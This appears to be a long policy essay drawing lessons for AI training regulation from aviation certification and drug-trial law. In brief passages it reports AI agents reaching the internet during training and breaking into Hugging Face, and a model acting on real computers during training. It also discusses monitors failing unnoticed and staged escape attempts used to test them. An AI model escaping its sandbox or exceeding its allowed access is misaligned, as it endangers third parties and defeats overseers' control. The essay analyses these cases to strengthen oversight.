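Boeing also predicted that a cell would vent, or release gas, about once in 10 million flight hours. It based this estimate on about 14,000 of GS Yuasa's industrial cells, none of which had failed. The statistical method was normal for the industry, but the NTSB found no documented analysis of whether cells in an aircraft would face the same stresses as cells in a factory or a power plant. Draft FAA guidance, which Boeing said it had used, called for extra caution when a maker couldn't fully justify its assumptions. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA didn't notice that the analysis failed to meet this guidance.

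On 7 January 2013, cleaners at Boston airport noticed smoke in the cabin of a parked Japan Airlines 787, and a mechanic found its battery on fire. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 flying to Tokyo made an emergency landing after a battery failed. By then the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate of one battery venting per 10 million flight hours, the expected number of ventings was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the prediction.

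Both airlines stopped flying their 787s on 16 January, and the FAA grounded the American ones the same day. It let them fly again from April, after Boeing had redesigned the battery, enclosed it in a steel case and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. Investigators never found out what had started the short circuit in Boston, but the steel case is meant to protect the aircraft whatever the cause. The Japan Transport Safety Board counted three overheating events before the fleet had flown 250,000 hours. The third came after the redesign, and the damage didn't spread beyond the battery.

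The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. It also found that no certification document linked each special condition to the assumptions and tests that were supposed to satisfy it. According to an NTSB letter, Boeing and FAA representatives said at a hearing that they had considered only venting with smoke and fire relevant to the second condition, although the written condition was much broader. An AI developer could narrow a broad duty in the same way, by reading "loss of control" to mean only the kinds of misbehaviour it already knows how to test for.

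The NTSB then asked the FAA to require a test in which engineers force one cell into thermal runaway under the worst conditions, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft. Engineers could have proposed that test in 2007, but the failures made it much harder to leave out. The NTSB also recommended bringing in independent experts early whenever a manufacturer wants to certify a new technology.

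### The 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as the twelfth variant of a design from the 1960s, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The software acted on the reading of one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

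Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. That rating allowed one failure in 100,000 flight hours instead of one in a billion, and it allowed a single faulty sensor to cause the failure. The rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. According to Business Jet Traveler, federal guidelines assumed that they would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

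The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability of pilot error. Its guidance lets a manufacturer assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. On the MAX, how reliable the equipment had to be therefore depended on an untested assumption about pilots. Plans for AI training make similar assumptions, such as that staff will read an alert and understand it. At OpenAI on 27 June 2026, staff did so only in part.

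The FAA also lets approved employees of a manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf, because they know the design and the agency has far too few engineers to check everything itself. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns about the software inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA. Boeing didn't adequately change the design. The House committee saw an inherent conflict of interest in the arrangement.

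Another reason the FAA did not look harder was that Boeing had an incentive to play down how new MCAS was. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed whether to describe it as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. Special conditions help only if someone recognises that a feature is novel, and the maker, which is usually the first to know, may prefer not to say so.

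A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both times a bad sensor reading had set off the MCAS software, and the crashes killed 346 people in total. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* summarises the findings of the House committee's Democratic majority, which blamed Boeing for the design and the FAA for poor oversight. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

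### The reforms of 2020 and 2024

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA, and the FAA must approve each company employee who checks designs on its behalf. Congress let company employees keep doing these checks, presumably because the FAA couldn't have replaced them all. It also told the FAA to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times, an instruction the agency carried out in its 2024 guidance.

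The guidance accompanied a new regulation, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which replaced criteria dating from 1970. The FAA had started the work decades before the MAX crashes, and expert groups had sent it recommendations by 2010, so the rule did not originate as a response to them. It deals mainly with latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur.

Suppose a pump and its backup each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and a failed backup goes unnoticed until the next inspection, with inspections every 5,000 hours. On average, the backup was last inspected 2,500 hours ago, so the chance that it has already failed is about 2,500 × 10^-5, or 2.5%. The aircraft then loses both pumps at a rate of 0.025 × 10^-5 = 2.5 × 10^-7 per hour, 250 times the target for a catastrophic failure. If the crew checks the backup before every five-hour flight, the rate falls to 2.5 × 10^-10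 per hour, which meets the target.

The 2024 rule limits how long an undetected fault may leave an aircraft one failure away from disaster, and it requires the inspections identified in a safety assessment. AI developers face the same problem when a monitor stops working unnoticed during a training run. A safety plan could require them to stage a forbidden action every day to check that the monitor still detects it.

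The FAA's general rules for airliners have changed much more slowly than the aircraft involved in accidents. Boeing redesigned the 787's battery in about three months, but the FAA took ten years to issue the guidance the NTSB had requested on justifying assumptions. The 2024 rule also addresses two NTSB recommendations from 1999 about jammed or failed flight controls. Special conditions partly make up for this delay, since the FAA can apply them to new aircraft while it works on the general rule.

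### Investigators, reports and groundings

At first the Commerce Department investigated accidents involving aircraft it had certified. Since 1974 the NTSB has been fully independent of the agencies it may have to criticise, which made it easier to blame the FAA for its part in the 787 fires. The NTSB doesn't assign legal liability, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide things from it. Boeing and GS Yuasa took part in the 787 investigation. The NTSB can't change a rule itself, but it publishes its recommendations and tracks whether the FAA has acted on them.

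AI has no such body. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour, but no law gave them a right to OpenAI's records, and none would give them access after an accident at another company.

Aviation regulators also learn from failures that hurt nobody. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* normally requires a manufacturer to tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect has caused any of 13 kinds of event, including a fire, an engine failure or a leak of flammable fluid near an ignition source. California's deadline for reporting most AI incidents is 15 days.

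Regulators can use these reports to decide what to permit. Twin-engine airliners once had to stay close to an airport in case an engine failed. The FAA now lets them fly farther away, but the maker has to help keep engine shutdowns rare across the world fleet. The limit is one shutdown per 20,000 engine hours for routes up to two hours from an airport, one per 50,000 for routes up to three hours, and one per 100,000 beyond that. Regulators can measure rates this low because airlines fly the same engines for millions of hours. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, before that model has built up much of a record.

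The FAA can also apply what it learns to aircraft it has already approved. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 and killed 230 people. Five years later the FAA ordered makers to review the fuel tanks of most large jets certified since 1958 and design any changes needed to meet its standards.

Grounding a fleet is much faster than changing a rule, but the regulator has to be willing to do it. The FAA grounded the 787 nine days after the first battery fire, although no one had died. It could also have grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had done so.

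## Aviation software: standards for what testing cannot prove

Aircraft makers can calculate whether a pair of hydraulic systems meets the billion-hour target because parts such as pumps wear out at a rate that engineers can measure on thousands of similar parts. They can't do this for software, which doesn't wear out. A program may contain a mistake from the day somebody writes it, and it fails whenever its inputs trigger that mistake. If one computer fails this way, a second one running the same program on the same inputs will fail at the same moment.

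### How long a test would take

A maker could instead test the whole program until it had run for enough hours without failing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that this would take far too long. A program that fails once in a billion hours runs for about 114,000 years, on average, before it fails. Ten test rigs would shorten the wait to 11,400 years, and makers can rarely afford more than ten.

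Even a billion hours without a failure would not establish that a program meets the target. If a program fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A program exactly on the target would run for a billion hours without failing 37% of the time, and one with three times the failure rate would do so 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that a program meets the target, its maker needs about three billion failure-free hours, and has to start again after changing the code. By the same arithmetic, the staff in the imaginary safety case above would need three billion staged escape attempts, not 300, to support a claim that the monitors miss no more than one in a billion.

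Engineers have looked for shortcuts, such as recording how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would become reliable enough for a ten-hour flight after 23 repairs. But rare bugs take a long time to find, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

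Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that although testing can reveal that failures aren't independent, even a hundred years without a joint failure would be too short to confirm that they are.

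### The industry's answer

Because testing could not show that finished software was safe enough, the industry set standards for how people write and check it. RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, published DO-178 in 1982 and revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2011. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the current version, DO-178C, as a way to comply with their rules.

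The maker first works out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. This determines the software's level, and each level has a list of objectives, such as checking that the requirements don't contradict each other and that the code meets them. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
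|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any software level. When engineers calculate whether an aircraft meets the billion-hour target, they include failure rates for pumps and wires but not for software.

The core of the method is tracing. Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that rise after landing to press the aircraft onto its wheels. They would be very dangerous in flight, so a maker might write this requirement, a simplified version of the one for the Airbus A320: once the pilots have armed the spoilers, they extend only if both main landing gear legs carry weight, or if the wheels are turning at more than 72 knots. A programmer turns this into a line of code:

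`extend = armed AND ((left_loaded AND right_loaded) OR wheels_fast)`

Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 combinations. At Level A, testers don't have to try them all, but they must show that each input can change the result by itself. Five tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Left leg loaded | Right leg loaded | Wheels fast | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Extend |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Stay down |
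| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Stay down |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, tests 3 and 5 only in wheel speed, and so on. At Level C, the tests only have to run every line of code at least once. The maker records the links from each requirement to its code and tests, and also traces them backwards. If a line of code doesn't trace back to any requirement, the maker has to remove it or explain what it is for.

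### When the process is sound and the aircraft isn't

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw with its right wheels first. The left wheels came down about nine seconds later, and the spoilers stayed down until then. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also cited the aircraft's design. The software met its requirement, but the requirement was wrong for that landing (test 3 in the table). MCAS also did what Boeing had specified when it pushed down the noses of two 737 MAXs.

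No one can show that software meeting all 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli note that no experiment could establish that a method of writing software achieves this, because researchers would have to measure the reliability of the software it produced. They thought the industry had to either accept reliability targets low enough to test or give up measuring reliability, and they liked neither option. The industry has in effect taken the second option for its most critical software.

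In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability in some cases, but that standards are unlikely to require it because it isn't practical in all of them. A company that only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's figures include one case where measurement is practical, a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it. Engineers could test it on a billion hours' worth of inputs in about two days. But a flight control program receives ten or more inputs every second, so tests can't run much faster than real time. An AI law should therefore require measurements where they are possible, such as how quickly a company can stop a model, and rely on rules about process only for the rest.

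Defenders of DO-178 usually point to its record. Large jets fly more than 50 million hours a year, so airlines accumulate the billion hours that no laboratory could in 20 years or less. Defenders say they know of no fatal airliner crash caused by code that failed to meet its requirements. There have been close calls. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up sharply near Perth because its software had started using data from a sensor that had failed four years earlier, though the crew landed safely. The makers had tested the software against its requirements, which did not cover that combination of faults.

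The record is good evidence that the industry as a whole writes careful code. It is weaker evidence about any one program, which has flown only some of those hours, and it doesn't show how much DO-178 contributed compared with good pilots and backup systems. Regulators didn't have this record in 1982. They accepted the standard because experienced engineers thought it addressed the mistakes programmers make. Lawmakers writing a list of objectives for AI training today would also have to rely on expert judgement, and those experts have had much less time to learn what goes wrong.

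### Why machine learning breaks the method

Suppose a manufacturer wants software that finds a runway in a camera image. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like in rain, at dusk or under snow, so engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled images. The network may work very well, but its behaviour comes from the images, and the only written requirement may be that it finds runways.

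Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that an engineer can't trace a requirement to a particular weight, because a weight of 0.0137 has no meaning that a person can read. They also explain that measuring how much of the code the tests have run becomes useless, because every input passes through the whole network and a single image can produce 100% coverage. With the spoilers, an untested line of code would show the maker that something was missing, but coverage can't show that a runway detector has never been given an image with snow.

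Once its weights are fixed, the network is still predictable in the sense that it responds consistently to similar inputs. But it is hard to know which inputs it will treat as similar, or how it will respond to an input unlike anything in its training data.

### What Europe allows

EASA has responded with a series of concept papers that tell applicants what evidence it expects. It asks for "learning assurance" in place of line-by-line tracing. A maker has to document where its data came from, show that the data covers the conditions in which the network will operate, and test the network on separate data. The maker also has to put a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs, and researchers are still working out how to do this.

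According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept machine learning only in software below Levels A and B, and only if engineers had trained the network on labelled examples before installing it. EASA approves early projects through special conditions, the procedure the FAA used for the 787's batteries. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* builds on EASA's framework because the existing British specifications were inadequate.

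EASA's guidance also separates training from use. Training happens on the ground, and the regulator concentrates on the finished network, which no longer changes. This is sensible for a runway detector, which isn't connected to an aircraft while it learns, but it would be much less sensible for a frontier model, which can act on real computers during training, as ROME did.

In November 2025 EASA moved towards formal rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works under their supervision, but leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, but the summary of its work that it gave to a conference of regulators in September listed only the first (EASA,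 2026).

In June 2026, EASA published a draft third edition of the concept paper. The draft covers reinforcement learning for the first time, and it also covers systems that operate with no person present. EASA took comments until 12 August and still described the paper as a proposal in September.

### What the United States allows

The FAA has not written new rules for machine learning. Under its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it uses existing rules wherever they are adequate and starts with uses where a mistake would do little harm. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and it will consider learned AI first. It also tells the industry to treat AI as a computer, not a person, because otherwise people may forget that the designer is responsible for what the AI does.

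Where the existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence will be enough for that project. Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a Level D function, since a pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. It gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA approved the method. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a pathfinder. One of those colleagues, Cofer, works for Collins, so the praise is not independent, but the approval shows that a regulator can accept a neural network without tracing each weight to a requirement.

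### A standard still in draft

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which publishes the European edition of DO-178, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning. The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, would supplement DO-178C by covering data and training. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service, and makers can't use it for anything above Level C.

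Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the committee's draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the network itself. This complaint resembles the old objection to DO-178. The FAA wants makers to set requirements for properties such as the expected error, how much the output shifts when the input changes slightly, and whether the data covers every valid input, and then to show that the installed system meets them.

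The FAA's approach is realistic for the software that the draft covers. The allowed rate for a major failure, the worst that Level C software can cause, is about one in 100,000 flight hours. A maker could be 95% confident of meeting that rate after 300,000 failure-free hours, which would take 100 simulators about four months. At Level B, where the allowed rate is 100 times lower, the same simulators would need 34 years. The simulated flights would also have to resemble real ones closely for the result to mean much. Above Level C, a maker can't trace a network's behaviour to requirements or test it for long enough, and the committee hasn't agreed on an alternative.

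Even this limited standard has taken a long time. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later edition and is due to publish a report in June 2027 on the gaps that edition would have to fill.

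## Drug trials: a plan filed before the first human dose

Chemists can't work out everything a new drug will do in the human body from its formula, much as engineers can't work out a neural network's behaviour from its weights, so someone has to take the drug to find out. Before a company first gives a new drug to people in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for the experiment and then wait up to 30 days. This is probably the closest existing law comes to requiring a safety plan for a training run, because it covers a dangerous stage of development, long before the company has anything to sell. American lawmakers and officials took nearly 60 years to arrive at this requirement, and the biggest steps followed disasters.

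### A law about labels

According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs and made companies list eleven dangerous ingredients, such as opium, on the label, but it didn't require anyone to test a drug. In 1911, in a case about a supposed cancer cure, the Supreme Court held that the Act did not ban false claims that a drug worked.

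Congress then banned false claims that were intended to defraud, but intent was very hard to prove. In the 1930s officials prosecuted the maker of Banbar, a diabetes remedy containing milk sugar and horsetail. He produced letters from grateful customers, and the officials matched a sample of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. He won anyway, because the court decided he had not meant to deceive his customers.

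In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, before shipping it across the country. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that it killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

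A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but the law allowed companies to sell untested drugs, even poisonous ones. The FDA had the legal power to seize this one only because Massengill had labeled it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, and it didn't.

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act didn't name any tests, but required adequate ones "by all methods reasonably applicable", so companies could have to do more as methods improved. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, or 180 if it extended the deadline, the company could start selling the drug.

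The Act did much less about experiments. It let the FDA make rules for drugs still under investigation, but Junod writes that the agency didn't use this power to regulate trials until 1961. Until then, a company could try a drug on patients without testing it on animals first.

### Thalidomide and the undefined standard

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. In 1961 it was found to cause severe birth defects. The FDA puts the toll at more than 10,000 babies in 46 countries. Few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had found the safety data inadequate and the agency had never approved the drug. But the manufacturer had sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without telling them the drug was experimental. The FDA links birth defects in 17 American babies to thalidomide.

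The check before sale had therefore worked, and the American injuries came from use before approval. AI laws that apply only at release have the same gap, as OpenAI's unreleased research model showed in 2026.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. A company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline, and it had to show that the drug was both safe and effective. People in trials had to be told that a drug was experimental and had to agree to take it. In 1963 the FDA issued rules requiring companies to file a plan before testing a new drug on people.

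The amendments required evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts, but did not define the phrase. For several years, companies learned what it meant mainly from letters rejecting their applications. The FDA published a definition in September 1969. It had asked panels of outside experts to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and it now badly needed a definition to get the ineffective ones off the market.

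One of these was Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics made by Upjohn. The company argued that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed its Panalba products and had prescribed more than 750 million doses since 1957. Thirty experts had unanimously judged the combination ineffective. In *Upjohn Company v. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban and agreed that the FDA's definition correctly stated what Congress had meant. The court found no adequate and well-controlled investigation among Upjohn's 54 documents, many of which were testimonials.

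Congress had enacted a standard seven years before the regulator spelled it out. That is encouraging for anyone drafting an AI law, but experts on drug trials already knew roughly what a good trial looked like. In a study published in 1948, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had randomly divided tuberculosis patients into a group that got the antibiotic streptomycin and a group that did not. Witnesses told Congress that a well-controlled study needed comparison groups, random assignment and precautions against bias. Many researchers had not followed these practices. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of trials had no comparison group.

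Congress made drug companies use a method that the best researchers had already developed. A law requiring "adequate" tests for loss of control would rely on researchers to invent a method later.

### The Investigational New Drug application

The plan that a company must file is called an Investigational New Drug application, or IND. The eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application*, the current text of the rules, requires it to include:

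- a general plan for the next year, with the reasons for the research, the number of patients and any serious risks that earlier studies suggest;
- a protocol for each trial, setting out who may take part, the doses, the largest planned dose and how doctors will monitor the effects;
- a brochure telling the doctors who run the trial what the drug does and which side effects to expect;
- details of how the company makes the drug and checks its purity;
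- the results of laboratory and animal tests, with the names and qualifications of the people who concluded from them that the trial was reasonably safe;
- any previous experience with the drug in humans, including the countries that have withdrawn it and why.

An independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve each trial. The company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the FDA objects, or sooner if the FDA agrees. A company can therefore still start a trial without the FDA's explicit approval, although since 1962 it has needed that approval to sell a new drug. The stricter rule for sales makes sense because a first trial exposes a few dozen closely watched people, while a drug on the market may expose millions.

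The amount of detail required grows as the company learns about the drug:

| Phase | Usual number of people | Main purpose | What the protocol must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Find out how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises | An outline, with full detail only on matters critical to safety |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug works for a particular condition and what its common short-term risks are | Every aspect of the trial, with alternatives for foreseeable changes |
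| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Weigh the drug's overall benefits and risks | The same as in Phase 2 |

At the end of Phase 2, the company can meet the FDA to agree on the design of the final trials. If the company runs them as agreed, the FDA presumes that their design is good enough for approval, unless there is a significant scientific development. The regulator and the company agree on the decisive tests once they know a good deal about the drug, much as the FAA writes special conditions for an actual aircraft. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 licensing proposal, takes a similar approach to the requirements for releasing an AI model.

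A company that wants to raise the dose beyond its protocol, or drop a safety test, must first file an amendment with the FDA and get the ethics committee's approval, but it doesn't have to wait for the FDA to reply. If volunteers are in immediate danger, it can change the protocol at once and tell the FDA afterwards. By contrast, California's SB 53 lets an AI company weaken its safety framework before publishing the change.

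### Reporting surprises

A company must tell the FDA within seven days of learning that its drug may have caused an unexpected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening. For other serious and unexpected reactions, it has 15 days after deciding that the reaction must be reported. A reaction is unexpected if the investigator's brochure doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, liver tissue death is unexpected if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, and a particular kind of stroke is unexpected if the brochure mentions only strokes in general.

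The definition discourages vagueness, because a company that predicts side effects vaguely has to report more of them. SB 53, by contrast, rewards vagueness. An AI law could work the same way as the drug rule. A developer that wrote only "the model may behave in unintended ways" would have to report every serious case, while one that had predicted a particular behaviour and described its safeguards against it would have to report only cases worse than it had predicted.

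Companies must also report laboratory or animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if nobody has been hurt. Filing a report does not count as admitting that the drug caused the harm, so companies have less reason to delay. In late May 2026, one of OpenAI's teams noticed that agents had reached the internet. If a 15-day deadline had started then, the report would have been due by mid-June, about three weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

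### The clinical hold

A clinical hold is an FDA order that stops a trial from starting or suspends one under way. The FDA wrote the procedure into its regulations in 1987. Its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that several commenters wanted this, though others objected to the proposed grounds for a hold.

The FDA can impose a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. It normally tries to settle the problem with the company first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA must reply within 30 days, but the trial can't resume until the FDA agrees, even if that deadline passes. A new trial, by contrast, can start if the FDA doesn't respond.

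In Phase 1, the FDA can order a hold if volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors aren't qualified, or if the brochure is misleading. It can also order one if the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risk. This last power would be especially useful for AI, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that the experiment is dangerous. Anthropic's draft bill would have required that proof. With the FDA's power, an AI regulator could tell a developer to stop until it had explained how its agents reached the internet.

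### The trial at Northwick Park

A company can satisfy all such rules and still badly injure people. TeGenero, a small German company, developed an antibody called TGN1412. It attached to CD28, a protein on the immune system's T cells, and activated the cells without the other signal they normally need. In animals it had mostly multiplied T cells that calm the immune system, so TeGenero hoped it would treat diseases in which the immune system attacks the body.

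Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation for an industry task force, reconstructs the first human dose:

1. The highest dose that had caused no observed harm in animal tests was 50 mg per kilogram of body weight.
2. The standard conversion for differences in body size turned this into a human dose of 16 mg/kg.
3. The usual safety factor of at least ten would have allowed 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 mg/kg.
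4. TeGenero used a factor of 160 instead, which gave 16 ÷ 160 = 0.1 mg/kg.

The volunteers would therefore receive one five-hundredth of the dose that had left the animals unharmed, which must have looked very cautious.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), by the doctors who later treated the six men, describes what happened. Staff started the infusions at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart. About an hour after their infusions, five of the men developed severe headaches. All six then had back pain, fever and falling blood pressure. Their immune systems were releasing huge amounts of cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. The median level of one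 cytokine rose more than a thousandfold in four hours.

Within 16 hours of the infusions, all six were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, but one developed dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes. Wilkinson (2006), in *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*, reports that fingers and toes had to be amputated.

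The schedule made the accident much worse. The eighth infusion was due to start 70 minutes after the first. If the first man had developed his headache after 60 minutes, the median time, staff would already have started seven infusions. If they had waited a day between the first man and the second, the drug would have injured only one person. The protocol also required blood samples to go to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results as the men got worse.

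### Why a large safety margin failed

Regulators found no contamination and no dosing error. The drug had done roughly what TeGenero designed it to do, but far more violently than in the animals. In 2010 Eastwood and colleagues, at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, published a likely explanation. The T cells that probably released most of the cytokines carry the drug's target, CD28, in humans but not in macaques, the monkeys TeGenero had used. A safety factor allows for people being somewhat more sensitive than monkeys, but it doesn't help if those cells lack the target in monkeys.

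Sims shows that a different calculation would have given a much lower dose. It starts from the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, known as the minimum anticipated biological effect level. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg for a man of 70 kg. Spread through about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, it gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. TGN1412 occupies half of the available CD28 at 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so the share occupied at the first dose was about

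18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88) ≈ 0.91

or roughly 90%. This may be a reasonable start for a drug that blocks a receptor. For one that switches on the immune system, Sims suggests less than 10%, which means about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the volunteers received. A laboratory experiment on human T cells, using the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had derived TGN1412, pointed to about 0.003 mg/kg.

Sims made this calculation after the accident, when everybody knew the answer had to be low. But the laboratory experiment dated from 2003, so much of the evidence was available before the accident. A later trial also supports the method. Researchers gave healthy volunteers the same antibody, raising the dose from about a thousandth of the London dose to about 7% of it, and saw no cytokine storm.

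Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007) reports that a British government expert group found the animal studies had met the regulatory requirements but had not predicted a safe dose. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they relied on smaller models in place of the large one. Evidence from smaller runs, which OpenAI gathered after the Hugging Face breach, is useful when a fault also appears in small models. But if the danger depends on an ability that only the large model has, a small one could behave perfectly for months without revealing the danger.

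Sims also asks why anyone would start with the highest dose they think is safe instead of the lowest they think is active. A developer could ask the same question about a model's access to other systems. If the previous model trained safely with 20 tools, the usual approach would be to give the next one the same 20. The equivalent of starting with the lowest active dose would be to give it only the three it needs for its first tasks and add others one at a time.

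### Europe rewrites its rules twice

The expert group made 22 recommendations, and a draft European guideline followed in March 2007. According to PharmaTimes' *Risk mitigation is key in FIM trials, industry insists*, the draft adopted the group's advice to base the first dose of a high-risk drug on the smallest expected biological effect.

Drug companies objected to the category of "high-risk" drugs. EFPIA, their European trade association, argued that risk is a continuum and that the same principles should apply to every drug. Another group, quoted in the consultation comments published by the European Medicines Agency (2007), pointed out that the label would trigger many extra studies and approvals, so regulators would have to define it narrowly. The agency dropped the category. PharmaTimes' *Final FIH trial guideline drops controversial high-risk definition* reports that under the final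 version, which took effect that September, companies were to identify risk factors for each drug and deal with them.

The industry had an obvious interest in avoiding the label, but its argument was sound, because a drug just below the threshold could be nearly as dangerous as one just above it. Compute thresholds for AI have the same weakness. They are still useful for deciding who has to file a plan, but they are a poor guide to how careful the plan should be.

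The final guideline also advised giving the first dose to one volunteer and watching that person for long enough before treating the next. It didn't set a single waiting period, because some drugs act within minutes and others take days. When different methods gave different starting doses, companies were to use the lowest unless they could justify another.

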